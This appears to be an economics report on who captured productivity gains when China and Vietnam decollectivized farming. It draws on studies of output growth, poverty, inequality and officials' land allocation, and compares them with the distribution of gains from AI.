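# Who Captures AI Productivity Gains? Evidence from Decollectivization and Liberalization Reforms

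## What does it mean to capture a productivity gain?

A productivity gain is more output from the same land, labour and equipment. People capture part of it when it reaches them as higher income, assets or lower prices. A country can produce far more while most of its people receive little of the increase.

Between the late 1970s and the 1990s, China and Vietnam broke up collective farms and let households work the land, Russia transferred state enterprises to private owners, and India removed many of the licences and tariffs that had controlled its industry. Output rose fast in China and Vietnam, and the first gains reached most rural households, while in Russia a few people ended up with the most valuable assets. People compare these reforms with artificial intelligence (AI) because AI also promises a large rise in output within a few years, under rules that decide who owns what produces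 it. Enough time has passed since the reforms to see who had gained ten or twenty years later, which is not yet possible with AI.

### Collective farms and what replaced them

On a collective farm, the households of a village or district worked pooled land under common management and divided what remained after the state had taken its share. Bruce and Li (2009), in *Crossing the River While Feeling the Rocks*, describe the Chinese version. Communes averaged 5,000 households and were divided into brigades, which were divided into production teams of 20 to 30 households. Each team had to sell the state a quota of grain or another staple at a price the state set. Members earned work points, a daily score that determined their share of the team's income. The points were supposed to reward effort, but supervision was so difficult that eventually every worker received the same number each day.

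The state also gained by paying low prices for crops and charging high prices for industrial goods. Chinese economists cited by Bruce and Li estimate that agriculture lost 600 to 800 billion yuan this way from the 1950s to the 1980s.

Decollectivization replaced collective farming with farming by individual households. In China and Vietnam, these households received a use right, meaning the right to farm and profit from land that the state or the collective still owned. China's arrangement, the household responsibility system, was in general use by 1983. Vietnam's changes came mainly under Doi Moi, the market reforms launched in 1986. Liberalization is the removal of state controls on prices, trade, investment or entry into business. The two kinds of reform depend on each other, since a family that may keep its surplus rice but not sell it can only eat it, store it or feed it to animals.

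### More output without new technology

If one household in a team of 25 spends extra days weeding and raises the harvest by 100 kilograms, and the team shares its harvest equally, that household receives 4 kilograms and the other 24 receive 96. If it farms its own plot with the same soil, seed and tools and owes a fixed quota, it keeps all 100. In a team of *n* households that share equally, each keeps 1/*n* of what its extra effort produces, so the reward for effort shrinks as the team grows.

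A team leader could fix this by paying each member for work done, but somebody would have to watch people spread over many fields and judge how well they had weeded. Families supervise themselves, and Bruce and Li report a consensus among economists that this makes household farms more efficient than large ones where labour is cheap. Households also know things that planners do not, such as which field floods in June. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to make the same point about Soviet industry, where planners could run standardized operations but lacked essential local knowledge.

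In the 1960s and 1970s, families in Chinese communes had small food plots, about 6 percent of the cultivated land, that were several times more productive than the collective's fields. This comparison overstates the advantage of family farming, because a family can put spare hours into a tiny plot, and more labour per hectare raises yields without any productivity gain in the sense used here. Labour figures are better evidence. By 1985, rice needed 22 percent fewer days of work per hectare than in 1978, maize 48 percent fewer and wheat 53 percent fewer, although harvests had grown.

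Some scholars instead credit the irrigation and machinery of the collective period. Sun and Chen tested the rival explanations on provincial data for 1970 to 1987. They used past weather shocks to isolate the effect of the reform, because provinces that reformed early may have differed from the rest in other ways. The effect remained positive and significant.

Gains of this kind are limited because better rules only bring a farm closer to what its land and tools can already produce. Once it gets there, further growth has to come from better seed, more fertilizer or new machines.

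### How a gain reaches people

The most direct way to capture a productivity gain is to hold the residual claim, the right to keep what is left after fixed obligations such as quotas, taxes or wages. Meng (2024), in *China’s Household Responsibility System in Contemporary China II*, treats the return of this claim to farmers as a defining feature of the Chinese reform, along with the sharing of land by head. A household that owes a fixed 300 kilograms keeps every kilogram it harvests beyond that, whereas one that owes 30 percent of its harvest keeps only 70 of each extra 100 kilograms.

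People who own neither land nor a business depend on wages, which rise when a change makes employers want more workers and fall when it lets them manage with fewer. Economists track this with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) defines its counterpart, the capital share, as income from investments. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could do most of the work people do.) Dividing income this way works better for factories than for farms, because a farming family's surplus pays for both its labour and its land.

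Lower prices pass productivity gains on to buyers, sometimes at the producers' expense. Chinese grain prices, for example, fell sharply during the good harvests of 1991 and 1992. Governments can also pass gains on by subsidizing food. China raised what it paid farmers after 1979 but kept food cheap in the cities, and by 1985 the subsidy had reached 27.5 billion yuan a year, equal to a quarter of the wage bill of all state employees. City families thus shared in the rural gain at the treasury's expense.

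The state captures part of the gain through taxes and quotas. A compulsory sale below the market price acts as a tax. If the state takes 30 tonnes and pays 60 percent of the market price, it has in effect taken 12 tonnes for nothing.

The last item is the sale value of the asset. If a plot yields a surplus *R* every year and the interest rate is *r*, a buyer should pay roughly *R/r* for it. At 5 percent, a plot with a surplus of 100 a year is worth 2,000. If the surplus rises to 140, the value rises to 2,800, so whoever has the right to sell the plot then can collect twenty years of the increase at once. Chinese villagers mostly could not collect this gain. Bruce and Li write that as cities spread, municipalities took rural land by compulsion, paid modest compensation and passed the land to urban users at much higher prices.

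### A village of 100 households

Suppose 100 households farm collectively, grow 100 tonnes of grain and deliver 20 to the state. They divide the other 80 equally, so each household keeps 0.8 tonnes. After reform the village grows 140 tonnes and delivers 30, leaving 110 for the households.

With equal plots, each household keeps 1.1 tonnes. Suppose instead that the households of 10 officials hold double plots. The village has 110 plot-shares (90 single and 20 for the officials), and each share leaves 1 tonne after deliveries. Each official's household keeps 2 tonnes, and every other household keeps 1. This is an example of elite capture, in which officials or other well-placed people take more of a reform's benefits than its rules were meant to give them.

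| Tonnes of grain | Before reform | Equal plots | Officials hold double plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village output | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Delivered to the state | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Kept by each ordinary household | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Kept by each official's household | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Gain to the 90 ordinary households | – | 27 | 18 |
| Gain to the 10 officials' households | – | 3 | 12 |
| Gain to the state | – | 10 | 10 |
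| Gini coefficient of grain kept | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The state gains 10 tonnes either way, so no one in the capital would notice the officials' double plots from the harvest or delivery figures. Ordinary households might not complain either, since they are better off than before in both cases, by 38 percent with equal plots and 25 percent when officials take double plots.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. With only two groups, it equals the poorer group's share of the population minus its share of income. Here the ordinary households are 90 percent of the village and keep 82 percent of the grain, so the coefficient is 0.08. That is very low, even though a tenth of the households took 40 percent of everything the villagers gained. Because the coefficient summarizes the whole distribution, a small group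 can gain a great deal without raising it much.

The example assumes that all land is equally productive and that each household's deliveries are proportional to the size of its plot. The second assumption favours ordinary families. If each household instead owed a flat 0.3 tonnes, the officials would keep about 2.25 tonnes and ordinary families 0.97, from the same fields.

### Income, ownership and power

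Grain in the barn is income. Two other things can concentrate as well, ownership and political power, and they need not move with income.

In rural China after the reform, income spread widely, but the collective still owned the land and officials kept the power to reassign plots. Bruce and Li note that some officials favoured frequent reassignment because it gave them opportunities for private profit. A family could therefore be much richer than in 1978 and still have little say over whether it would farm the same field the following year.

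Trammell and Ho draw a similar distinction for AI. A universal basic income would pay everyone cash but leave ownership of the machines unchanged. Under universal basic capital, every citizen would own income-earning assets such as company shares, and could vote those shares. A sovereign wealth fund falls between the two, because the state owns and controls the assets on citizens' behalf. All three could pay out the same amount. Advocates of wider ownership worry that a state could stop paying people whose labour it no longer needed. Trammell and Ho find this perhaps too fatalistic, since rich countries already support the elderly and the disabled at great expense.

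Concentrated income can give its recipients power over the rules. Stiglitz (2017) argues in *The coming great transformation* that in the United States, rules that let corporations appropriate knowledge also leave them with more money to influence later rules.

### The first allocation and what happens later

Who receives an asset on the first day and who holds it ten years later are separate questions, and a country can do well on one and badly on the other. Return to the village with equal plots, where every household keeps 1.1 tonnes. Over the following years illness or debt forces 10 families to give up their land, and 10 neighbours take it over. The neighbours now keep 2.2 tonnes, the 10 landless families keep none, and the Gini coefficient is 0.18, more than double its level when officials rigged the plots at the start. (This leaves out whatever the families received for the land and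 any wages they now earn, which in a growing economy could be considerable.)

Unless they find other work, those 10 families are worse off than they were under the collective, although the village grows 40 percent more grain. Stiglitz points out that, for trade liberalization and labour-saving technology in general, economists showed only that the winners *could* compensate the losers under certain conditions, not that they would. One group can end up with more than the whole gain, leaving others worse off.

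Transfer rules strongly affect how long an initial allocation lasts. China at first banned selling land-use rights or using them as collateral. The ban kept families in trouble from losing their plots to lenders, but it also kept families that were doing well from borrowing against their land to buy a pump. Chinese policymakers were still debating this tradeoff between security and efficiency three decades later. The claim that gains were widely shared therefore applies to a particular year, and can hold for 1984 but not for 2004.

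### Existing comparisons with AI

No published work appears to compare how gains were divided in these four countries with how gains from AI are divided. The nearest comparison involving land is *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It models its proposed "AI Homestead" on the nineteenth-century US Homestead Act, which transferred 270 million acres of public land to settlers, to the detriment of native peoples. The AI Homestead would give citizens economic rights in their data and local communities a share of computing capacity. The proposal concerns the first allocation of assets, so it is less useful for the Chinese problem of dividing an enterprise that was already running.

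Other writers address only part of the subject. Stiglitz compares AI robots with globalization and liberalization, but mostly considers workers in rich countries. Frey uses the Soviet case to examine whether central control stifles invention, and doesn't address who would receive the proceeds. In Vietnam, the vocabulary of the old reforms is now applied to data. Vân Hà, in *From digital transformation to "digital production methods"*, quotes the Communist Party leader To Lam calling data "an important means of production", a Marxist term that also covers land. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) states the general principle most plainly, that distribution is part of the system of production and ownership rather than a correction to make afterwards.

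Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to make growth come "very easily" but not the distribution of wealth (*Growth is really easy; it's the distribution that's hard*, The Korea Times, 2026). China's villages achieved both growth and distribution for a time. To learn about AI from their experience, we have to find a condition that the two cases share and show that it affected who gained.

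## How much did household farming raise output in China, and who gained first?

China's crop output grew by 42 percent between 1978 and 1984, as households took over the land from the collectives. Bruce and Li report that grain output rose from 305 million to 407 million tonnes on a smaller area, and that cotton output nearly tripled. Over the same period, the state raised the prices it paid for crops, and farmers doubled their use of chemical fertilizer. Economists have therefore disputed since the 1980s how much of the growth to credit to the household responsibility system. They disagree less that most of the rural population gained first.

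### What an extra day of work earned

In a team of 30 workers who share the harvest equally, a worker whose extra day of weeding adds 3 kilograms of grain receives 0.1 kilograms. Under a household contract, her family keeps all 3 kilograms once it has met its quota. Economists call the team's weak reward a free-rider problem, because each worker does best to let the others weed, which leaves the whole team with a poor harvest.

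Work points were meant to pay for effort directly, but Lin (1989), in *The Household Responsibility System in China's Rural Reform*, shows that with perfect supervision they would have overpaid for extra work. Suppose a team harvests an average of 6 kilograms per day worked, and one more day adds 3. If the team leader records the extra day accurately, the worker takes home about 5.9 kilograms more, though the harvest grew by only 3, and the difference comes out of her neighbours' shares. If nobody records it, she gets only 0.1 kilograms more, her share of the extra harvest. Actual rewards fell between these two amounts, depending on how closely the leader watched. Scattered fields were hard to supervise, and Lin adds that careless weeding shows only at harvest, when the weather may have affected the crop more than the weeding did.

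McMillan, Whalley and Zhu (1987), in *Incentive Effects of Price Rises and Payment-System Changes*, estimated that peasants in 1978 worked as if they kept 30 percent of what their extra effort produced, or 0.9 of the 3 kilograms in the example. That is far more than a thirtieth, so work points did give peasants some incentive. But by the paper's estimates, the incentive was weak enough to leave the effective quality of labour at about 60 percent of its 1984 level.

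National statistics don't measure effort directly, but Lin found indirect evidence of it in the falling number of days worked. An acre of wheat took 155 days of labor in 1980 and 100 in 1983. Tractors cannot explain the drop, because the area ploughed by tractor shrank by 18 percent over the same period while harvests grew. Either people did more each day, or they stopped recording days on which they had done little. Both would follow from the new contract, and either way families had time for other work.

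### The contract and how it spread

Under the household responsibility system, families held their plots on contracts that at first ran for one to three years. They had to sell a quota of staple crops to the state at its price, pay taxes, and contribute to the team's welfare and investment funds. Villages generally divided the land by household size rather than number of workers, so a couple with four small children received as much as a household of six adults. To keep shares equal, they split the average holding, about 1.2 acres, into nine separate tracts. Teams usually still provided some services, such as tractor ploughing and irrigation upkeep. Details varied because each locality wrote its own contracts, and a minority of villages auctioned part of their land for a fee.

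A family's right to the surplus is worth much less if officials raise the quota after every good harvest, because extra work this year then increases what the family owes next year, and it no longer keeps the full 3 kilograms. McMillan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But according to *Role of Inputs, Institutions, and Technical Innovations in Stimulating Growth* (Fan and Pardey, 1995), the basic grain quota had hardly changed since 1953, so most of the additional grain the state bought counted as above-quota grain, for which it paid a premium.

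After 1979 the state paid 20 percent more for quota grain and raised the premium on above-quota grain from 30 to 50 percent. If the old quota price was 100, the above-quota price rose from 130 to 180. The average price rise (22 percent for major crops in 1979) therefore understates how much more a farmer could earn from extra output.

Household contracts were illegal when some production teams in Anhui, a poor province prone to flood and drought, secretly divided their land among households in 1978. Those teams brought in far larger harvests than their neighbours. The Communist Party's Central Committee still prohibited household contracts in September 1979, but then tolerated them in poor regions and accepted them everywhere in late 1981. About 1 percent of production teams had switched by the end of 1979, 14 percent a year later, 45 percent by October 1981, 80 percent by the end of 1982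 and 98 percent by the end of 1983.

Lin describes the switch to household farming as a spontaneous change that peasants devised and that spread on its merits to rich and poor regions alike. The economist Zhun Xu disputes that account in the magazine Monthly Review. Shanghai declared in 1980 that it would keep its collectives, but gave them up quickly once it decided to follow national policy in 1982. Beijing also held out until Hu Yaobang, the party's national leader, criticized its officials that year. The dates are compatible with both accounts, since nearly half the teams had switched before the party fully approved, but some of the richest places switched under pressure. It is fair to say that peasants chose household farming in Anhui, but not in the Shanghai suburbs.

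### How much of the growth came from the contract

The most influential estimate is that of Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*. Provinces converted their teams at different speeds, and Lin used the differences to separate the contract from everything else that was changing. His data cover 28 provinces from 1970 to 1987. In simplified form he estimated

ln(crop output) = province effect + year effect + *a* · ln(inputs) + *b* · (share of teams converted)

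where the inputs are land, labour, farm capital and fertilizer. The province effect absorbs lasting differences such as soil, and the year effect absorbs whatever affected the whole country at once. What remains, *b*, is the gain when a province goes from no household contracts to nothing but household contracts. Lin's value was about 0.19, which means 21 percent more output from the same inputs, or roughly half of the 42 percent by which crop output grew.

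Most of the other half came from additional inputs, especially fertilizer. Higher state prices accounted for about 16 percent of the growth, which overlaps with the share for inputs because higher prices raised output mainly by leading farmers to use more inputs. Other market reforms had very little effect in these years.

McMillan and colleagues reached a similar result using national totals. In 1979, while nearly all teams still farmed collectively, crop prices rose by 22 percent relative to industrial goods and productivity (output relative to inputs) rose by 4 percent. They used this to estimate how strongly effort responds to reward. By 1984 prices had risen 43 percent in all and productivity 37 percent, and they attributed a quarter of the productivity gain to prices and three-quarters to the new incentives. Their published version, *The Impact of China's Economic Reforms on Agricultural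 Productivity Growth* (1989), puts the incentive share at a little over three-quarters. On that estimate, the incentives account for about 40 percent of the growth in output, because part of that growth came from using more inputs.

This estimate depends heavily on data from a single year, 1979. If effort responds to reward more strongly than those data indicate, incentives could account for as little as 40 percent of the productivity gain, and if less strongly, as much as 79 percent. The method also counts better seeds and a better match of crops to land as incentive effects, so the three economists say it may exaggerate the contract's advantage.

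To measure what such studies had left in the remainder, Fan and Pardey added spending on agricultural research over the previous seven years to the inputs. They attributed 19 percent of the growth from 1979 to 1984 to research, 24 percent to conventional inputs and 39 percent to institutional change, leaving 18 percent unexplained. They concluded that earlier work had overstated the effect of the reforms. However, their measure of reform is crude because it treats every province as reformed from 1979, when only one team in a hundred had household contracts. It therefore cannot separate the effect of the contracts from that of the price rises that year.

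The economists Jikun Huang and Scott Rozelle found that new technology, mainly hybrid seed and a second crop each year, explained nearly 40 percent of the growth in rice yields from 1978 to 1984. Bruce and Li report that Huang and Rozelle attributed 35.6 percent to the household contract, while others cite their figure as 30 percent.

| Study | What grew | Share credited to reform | What the share covers |
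|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, 1992 | Crop output | 49% | The household contract |
| McMillan and colleagues | Farm productivity | 75% (about 40% of output growth) | All productivity growth not due to prices |
| Fan and Pardey | All agricultural output | 39% | All reforms of 1979–84 |
| Huang and Rozelle | Rice yields | 30–36% | The household contract |

Other scholars look further back. Gao (2017), in *Industrialization and China's Agricultural Development, 1949–1985*, argues that the factories of the 1960s and 1970s laid the material foundation for the reform. After the famine of 1959 to 1961, planners raised the share of industrial investment that served agriculture from 2.9 percent to 9 percent. Farmers used 0.9 kilograms of chemical fertilizer per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare) in 1965, 3.95 in 1978 and 8.05 in 1984, most of it made in Chinese factories. Fertilizer also became cheaper relative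 to grain.

Sun and Chen estimate in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth* that 1 percent more fertilizer raised crop output by about 0.15 percent. At that rate, the doubling of fertilizer use after 1978 would have added about 11 percent to output, a quarter of the total growth. Gao's figures show that the fertilizer industry predates the contract, but not whether collective teams would have used the extra fertilizer as well as households did.

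Xu's main objection is that Lin matched each year's harvest with the share of teams that had switched by the end of that year, even though a team that divided its land in November had already harvested its crop collectively. When Xu used the previous year's share instead, the effect of the contract was no longer statistically significant.

Sun and Chen accepted the correction and still estimated that the reform raised output from the same inputs by 31 to 35 percent. They used past weather to isolate the reform's effect, and they left out year effects because provinces switched at nearly the same time. The calendar year alone accounts for 93 percent of the variation in the adoption figures, so controlling for it would leave little difference between provinces to compare. Without year effects, though, the estimate also includes any nationwide improvement that Sun and Chen did not measure, such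 as new seed. Their use of weather also assumes that a flood affects the next year's harvest only by pushing teams to divide their land, but a flood can also wreck ditches and kill draft animals.

Comparing places within one province keeps nationwide changes from distorting the results. The economist Chris Bramall compared counties in Sichuan and found that grain yields grew no faster in those that broke up their collectives early than in those that did so late. This is the hardest finding for Lin's side to explain, though the early counties may have been the poorest, with less to gain. Grain yields also don't measure the days of work that the contract saved, or the gains from land that families moved out of grain and into cotton and oilseeds, where output grew at least three times as fast.

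Part of the recorded growth may be grain that teams had hidden before the reform, when reporting a smaller harvest could mean a smaller quota. Using the data she considered most plausible, Carol Carolus attributed no more than 20 percent of the growth in crop value to the contract.

A reasonable estimate is that the household contract accounted for a third to a half of the growth in crop output. The lower end is safer because most of the higher estimates include some effect of seeds and research. Even a third is large for a change that required no new machines. Part of the gain was a recovery of lost productivity. McMillan and colleagues calculate that Chinese farming was about 10 percent less productive in 1977 than in 1952, when peasants had last farmed their own land.

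The dispute over what raised output matters less for who gained. A family that had met its quota kept the extra grain whether it came from harder work, a new hybrid or fertilizer from a plant the state had built in 1970. In a collective team, the extra grain from that fertilizer would have slightly raised the value of everyone's work points.

### Rural incomes and poverty

The average rural resident's annual income rose from 134 yuan in 1978 to 355 yuan in 1984. Prices rose too, but Bruce and Li estimate that income grew about 15 percent a year after inflation, compared with 2.3 percent before the reform. Food consumption, which can be compared without correcting for prices, also increased. Between 1978 and 1984, annual consumption per person rose from 195 to 250 kilograms of grain, from 7.7 to 12.9 kilograms of pork, and from 2 to almost 4 kilograms of eggs.

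Part of farmers' extra income came from the state paying more for the same crops, rather than from higher productivity. The 43 percent rise in crop prices relative to industrial goods transferred income to the countryside, partly reversing decades of transfers in the other direction.

Families spent much of the money on houses, which made up 85 percent of farmers' investment in 1982. The village could reassign a family's fields after a year or two, but it did not reassign houses.

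Estimates of poverty differ widely because they depend on the poverty line used. Ravallion and Chen (2004), in *Aprender del éxito*, used a line of 850 yuan a year in rural areas, at 2002 prices. Bruce and Li, who draw on the same two economists, report that the share of all Chinese below the line fell from 53 percent in 1981 to 8 percent in 2001, with half of the fall in the first few years of the 1980s. They put the rural share at 76 percent in 1980 and 23 percent in 1985. Another series shows rural poverty falling from 33 percent in 1978 to 11 percent in 1984. Figures for the years before 1981 are less reliable, since 1981 is the first year with credible survey data, according to Chen and Ravallion (2020), in *Reconciling the Conflicting Narratives on Poverty in China*.

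Their paper allows a rough count of the people who had left poverty by 1985. By the official poverty lines, the number of poor Chinese fell by about 400 million over four decades of reform, and 140 million of that fall came after 1985, so some 260 million people had already crossed the official line by then. The same subtraction gives about 150 million on the World Bank's line of $1.90 a day, which is nearly twice as high as the official line of 1985. The comparison suggests that many families rose above the official line, which covered little more than 2,100 calories a day from coarse grain and potatoes, without reaching the higher one.

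*China's (uneven) progress against poverty* (2007) finds that agriculture did more than industry or services to reduce poverty between 1980 and 2001, while taxes on farmers hindered that progress. Bruce and Li cite an estimate that public investment accounted for 12 percent of agricultural growth from 1978 to 1984 but 45 percent of the fall in poverty.

How much credit the reform deserves also depends on the starting point. Ravallion's *Poverty in China since 1950* compares China with South Korea and Taiwan, and attributes about two-thirds of Chinese poverty in 1980 to the path China took under Mao. By this estimate, China was largely catching up in the early 1980s, and it took 10 to 20 years to recover the lost ground.

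### Inequality in the villages and the gap with the cities

Rural income inequality fell at first, even though villages stopped dividing income equally. World Bank estimates put the Gini coefficient of rural incomes at 0.32 in 1978 and 0.22 in 1982. The likely reason is that a collective shared income only among its own members, so a team on bad soil could be much poorer than one on good soil. Household farming spread early in poor districts, which had the most to recover, and families there partly caught up with the rest. Dividing land by headcount kept differences within each village small.

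The fall lasted only a few years. The coefficient was back to 0.27 in 1984 and 0.30 in 1985, as some families farmed better than others or could afford more fertilizer and equipment, and it kept rising after that. Bruce and Li also mention growing extortion by local officials in villages that had done well.

Cities had been far richer than the countryside, and for a while the ratio narrowed:

| Yuan per person | 1978 | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 |
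|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural income | 134 | 310 | 355 | 398 |
| Urban income | 316 | 573 | 660 | 749 |
| Urban income as a multiple of rural | 2.36 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.88 |

The gap between urban and rural incomes grew from 182 yuan in 1978 to 277 in 1981, slipped to 263 in 1983 and reached 305 in 1984. It widened overall because urban incomes started much higher, even though they rose by a smaller percentage than rural ones. City families also gained, as their incomes doubled before adjusting for inflation and they still bought subsidized food.

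### What the state and the villages gave up

The urban food subsidy, 27.5 billion yuan in 1985, was the state's largest cost, and it grew with every good harvest. If about 800 million rural people each had 221 yuan more income in 1984 than in 1978, their combined annual income rose by roughly 175 billion yuan before adjusting for inflation, more than six times the subsidy. The state also gained, because it got more grain and a guaranteed supply for the cities while spending less on farming. Its investment in agriculture fell from 6.2 billion yuan in 1979 to 3.4 billion in 1983, and households invested more than enough to make up the difference.

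By 1985 the government wanted to recover some of the money, so it abolished the 50 percent premium on above-quota grain and paid one average price instead. A farmer who had sold half his grain at the quota price of 120 and half at 180 would now get 150 for all of it. His total would be unchanged, but he would earn a sixth less for each extra sack. Grain and cotton output fell soon afterwards, although agriculture as a whole still grew by about 4 percent a year.

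Families gained time as well as money, and they spent much of that time working in rural industry. The state barred peasants from moving to the cities, so people no longer needed on the farm had to find work nearby. The number of rural people in non-farm jobs rose from 31 million in 1978 to 52 million in 1984. Many of those jobs were in workshops that township and village governments had inherited from the communes.

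Some things the collectives had provided deteriorated. Collective investment in farming fell from 8.7 billion yuan in 1979 to 2.1 billion in 1985. Where villages divided up forest as they had fields, families cut the trees faster than they grew back. The reform also disrupted the network of county, brigade and team staff who had been introducing hybrid rice.

Health care was the most serious loss. Under the commune, a team set aside a welfare fund and a basic ration before it paid for work points, and village medical schemes depended on this kind of collective money. Contracts still required payments into a welfare fund, but the team no longer held the harvest and had to collect from each household. Most village schemes had collapsed by the mid-1980s, and patients paid for treatment themselves. Income statistics do not include this loss, so a family with a sick parent could be worse off even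 if its measured income had risen a lot.

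## Did officials take the best land when Vietnam broke up its collectives?

Vietnamese officials could easily have kept the best fields for themselves when they divided the collective farms after 1988, and in some villages they did. But a national survey five years later found that families with government jobs held less land than similar neighbours. It is harder to establish whether their land was of better quality.

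### From output contracts to household farms

Farmers in northern Vietnam had worked in cooperatives since around 1960, earning work points much as Chinese farmers did. In January 1981, as food grew scarce, the Communist Party issued Directive 100, which let cooperatives contract land to households for one to three years. A household planted, tended and harvested its plot, delivered a set quantity of grain and could sell the rest. It still had to buy ploughing services, seed, water and fertilizer from the cooperative.

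*No Responsibility and No Rice* (Raymond 2008) reports that rice output per person rose from 226 kilograms in 1981 to 256 in 1982. Then some cooperatives raised quotas to cover their own costs. Official surveys in the north found that farmers kept only 20 percent of their crop after production costs, taxes and fees. *Vietnam* (Pingali and Xuan 1992) concludes that the contracts raised productivity, but that rice output grew more slowly than the population and yields stayed below those of Southeast Asian countries with similar growing conditions.

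The party adopted the Doi Moi reforms in December 1986, but most farmland remained under collective rules for another year and a half. In 1987 the rice harvest fell by 6 percent, and by early 1988 famine affected about 40 percent of the northern rural population. That April the party's Resolution 10 ended compulsory collective labour. Together with the Land Law of 1988, it gave households use rights to crop land for 10 to 15 years and let them sell their crops to private buyers. The state took the land back when a family moved away or stopped farming, and families could not legally lease, exchange or mortgage their plots. Cooperatives had divided nearly all their land by 1990.

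Rice output per person rose from 242 kilograms in 1987 to 293 in 1989, or 21 percent. Because 1987 was a bad year, 1982 is a fairer baseline, and the increase from then was 14 percent. Exports rose from 0.91 million tons in 1988 to 1.95 million in 1992, although the state spent very little on irrigation or farm research. The government also freed prices and trade in these years, so the gains cannot all be attributed to household farming.

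The gains seem to have reached most farmers. In 1996 and 1997, an American charity and the Women's Union of Vietnam asked more than 1,500 applicants for small rural loans to rate their current living standards, and those before Doi Moi, against the village average. Raymond found that the ratings improved by similar amounts whatever the applicant's region or farm size. Since a whole village cannot rise above its own average, people were probably comparing themselves with their own past.

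### Why observers expected capture

The government in Hanoi could not divide four million hectares itself, because it did not know how many workers each family had or which fields were fertile. It left the job to the communes, the lowest level of government. Its guidelines told cadres (local party and government officials) to consider the size of each family's workforce and the land it had farmed before collectivization. The law also capped each household's share at a tenth of the village's farmland, but this restrained almost no one, since a cadre in a village of 100 households could take ten times the average plot and stay within the cap.

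The cadres who divided the land were often the managers of the old cooperatives, and had lived better than their neighbours under that system. The reform threatened their jobs, and in the early 1990s the number of cadres working for cooperatives fell by as much as half. The anthropologist Shaun Malarney described local politicians as caught between a party that demanded impartiality and relatives who expected favours. Even under Directive 100, a farmers' representative in Vinh Phu province had told government researchers that managers were "biased" in handing out contracts.

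Several scholars concluded that officials did capture land. The historian Gabriel Kolko wrote in 1997 that cadres in many villages immediately began giving the best land to their relatives. Ngo Vinh Long argued in 1993 that veterans and demobilized soldiers received less than they were due and were over-represented in the land disputes that followed.

### Two benchmarks

World Bank economists Ravallion and van de Walle tested these accounts in *Land Allocation in Vietnam's Agrarian Transition*. They used national survey data from 1992 and 1993 on what 2,810 farm households consumed, including home-grown food, and how much crop land each had received. They converted unirrigated land to its irrigated equivalent based on the profit it earned, so a hectare of unirrigated land counted as 0.24 irrigated hectares in the northern uplands and 0.91 in the Mekong Delta.

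They then estimated how consumption depends on land, comparing families within the same commune:

ln(consumption) = commune effect + *b* · ln(land) + effects of household size, schooling, jobs and so on

For the whole sample, *b* was about 0.13, so a household with twice as much land consumed roughly 10 percent more. The effect is small partly because families also lived on wages, private gardens and livestock.

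Ravallion and van de Walle used this equation to calculate what each family would have consumed under two benchmark divisions of land. In the first, every person in a commune has the same amount. In the second, land moves from families who would gain little from an extra hectare to families who would gain more, until no further move raises the commune's total consumption. A perfect market would produce the same division as the second benchmark, because the families who could do most with the land would outbid the others.

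| | Actual division | Equal land | Ideal market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per household (thousand dong) | 5,258 | 5,346 | 5,448 |
| Inequality of consumption (Theil index, 0 = equal) | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.150 |
| Households below the poverty line | 68.5% | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| Severity of poverty (higher = worse) | 9.3 | 8.9 | 10.3 |

The actual division achieved 95 to 99 percent of the maximum consumption, with the lowest share in the Mekong Delta and the highest on the north coast. Compared with the ideal market, it left the poorest families about 15 percent better off and the richest about 20 percent worse off. Ravallion and van de Walle conclude that the people who divided the land gave up some output to protect the poor. This holds in comparison with the ideal market, but equal plots would have produced slightly more consumption than the actual division, with less poverty and the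 same inequality, so part of the lost output did not make the outcome more equal.

A corrupt division could also have reached 95 to 99 percent of maximum consumption, so that result doesn't show that officials were honest. In the earlier example, 10 officials hold double plots in a village of 100 households. If the families are otherwise identical and *b* is 0.13, the village still reaches 99.7 percent of its maximum consumption, and each official's family consumes only about 10 percent more than its neighbours. This is because total consumption barely depends on who holds the land.

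The paper may also overstate how much the poor gained and the rich lost from the actual division of land, compared with an ideal market. Its formula assumes that such a market would give extra land to any family that consumed more than its size, schooling and other recorded traits would predict. Such a family may farm well, but it may also have had a lucky year or misreported its spending. In the last two cases, the formula still counts it as a rich family to which the cadres gave too little land.

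### How much land officials' families held

The strongest evidence against widespread capture is how the land was allocated. Ravallion and van de Walle found that, within the same commune, a family with a government job held about 15 percent less allocated land than a similar family without one, and a family with a state enterprise job held 16 percent less. In an ideal market, both groups would have received more land than their neighbours, perhaps because they had better access to credit or fertilizer.

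Household size mattered most in determining how much land a family received. Nationally, a household with twice as many members over age five received about 60 percent more land. In the north, cadres also gave more land to families with many working-age adults. Schooling made no difference, although better-educated families would have produced more with extra land.

These results do not rule out favouritism. A commune might have given less land to families with salaries because they needed it less, and officials could have avoided part of that cut themselves without the average showing it. The survey did not record party membership, and Ravallion and van de Walle did not separately estimate how much land went to families with cooperative jobs, who were closest to the decisions. If managers had also taken the best buffaloes and tools, these families might have earned more from the land they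 had. Ravallion and van de Walle found no such advantage for allocated land, though they found signs of one for private fishponds and other water in parts of the north.

The study also covers only land that cooperatives allocated for annual crops. Cooperatives could hold back 10 to 15 percent of their land for newcomers and returning soldiers, renting it out in the meantime, and they auctioned some plots for a few years at a time. The process for forests and orchards was slower and more haphazard. The sample leaves out 419 farming households that reported no allocated land, about one for every seven it includes. Ravallion and van de Walle doubt that cadres deliberately excluded anyone, because they think neighbours would not have accepted such visible destitution. If cadres did exclude some households, the study has missed the worst cases.

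There is little evidence on the quality of the land, which was Kolko's main complaint. Families in the survey reported how much of their annual crop land was good, but their answers do not separate the allocated plots from the rest. Families with government jobs consumed about 15 percent more than others with the same amount of land, which could be due to their salaries or to better fields. However, many villages gave each family a mixture of good and poor plots. Tomomi Tanaka, who studied one northern village, described how its land allocation committee went to great lengths to make the shares equal.

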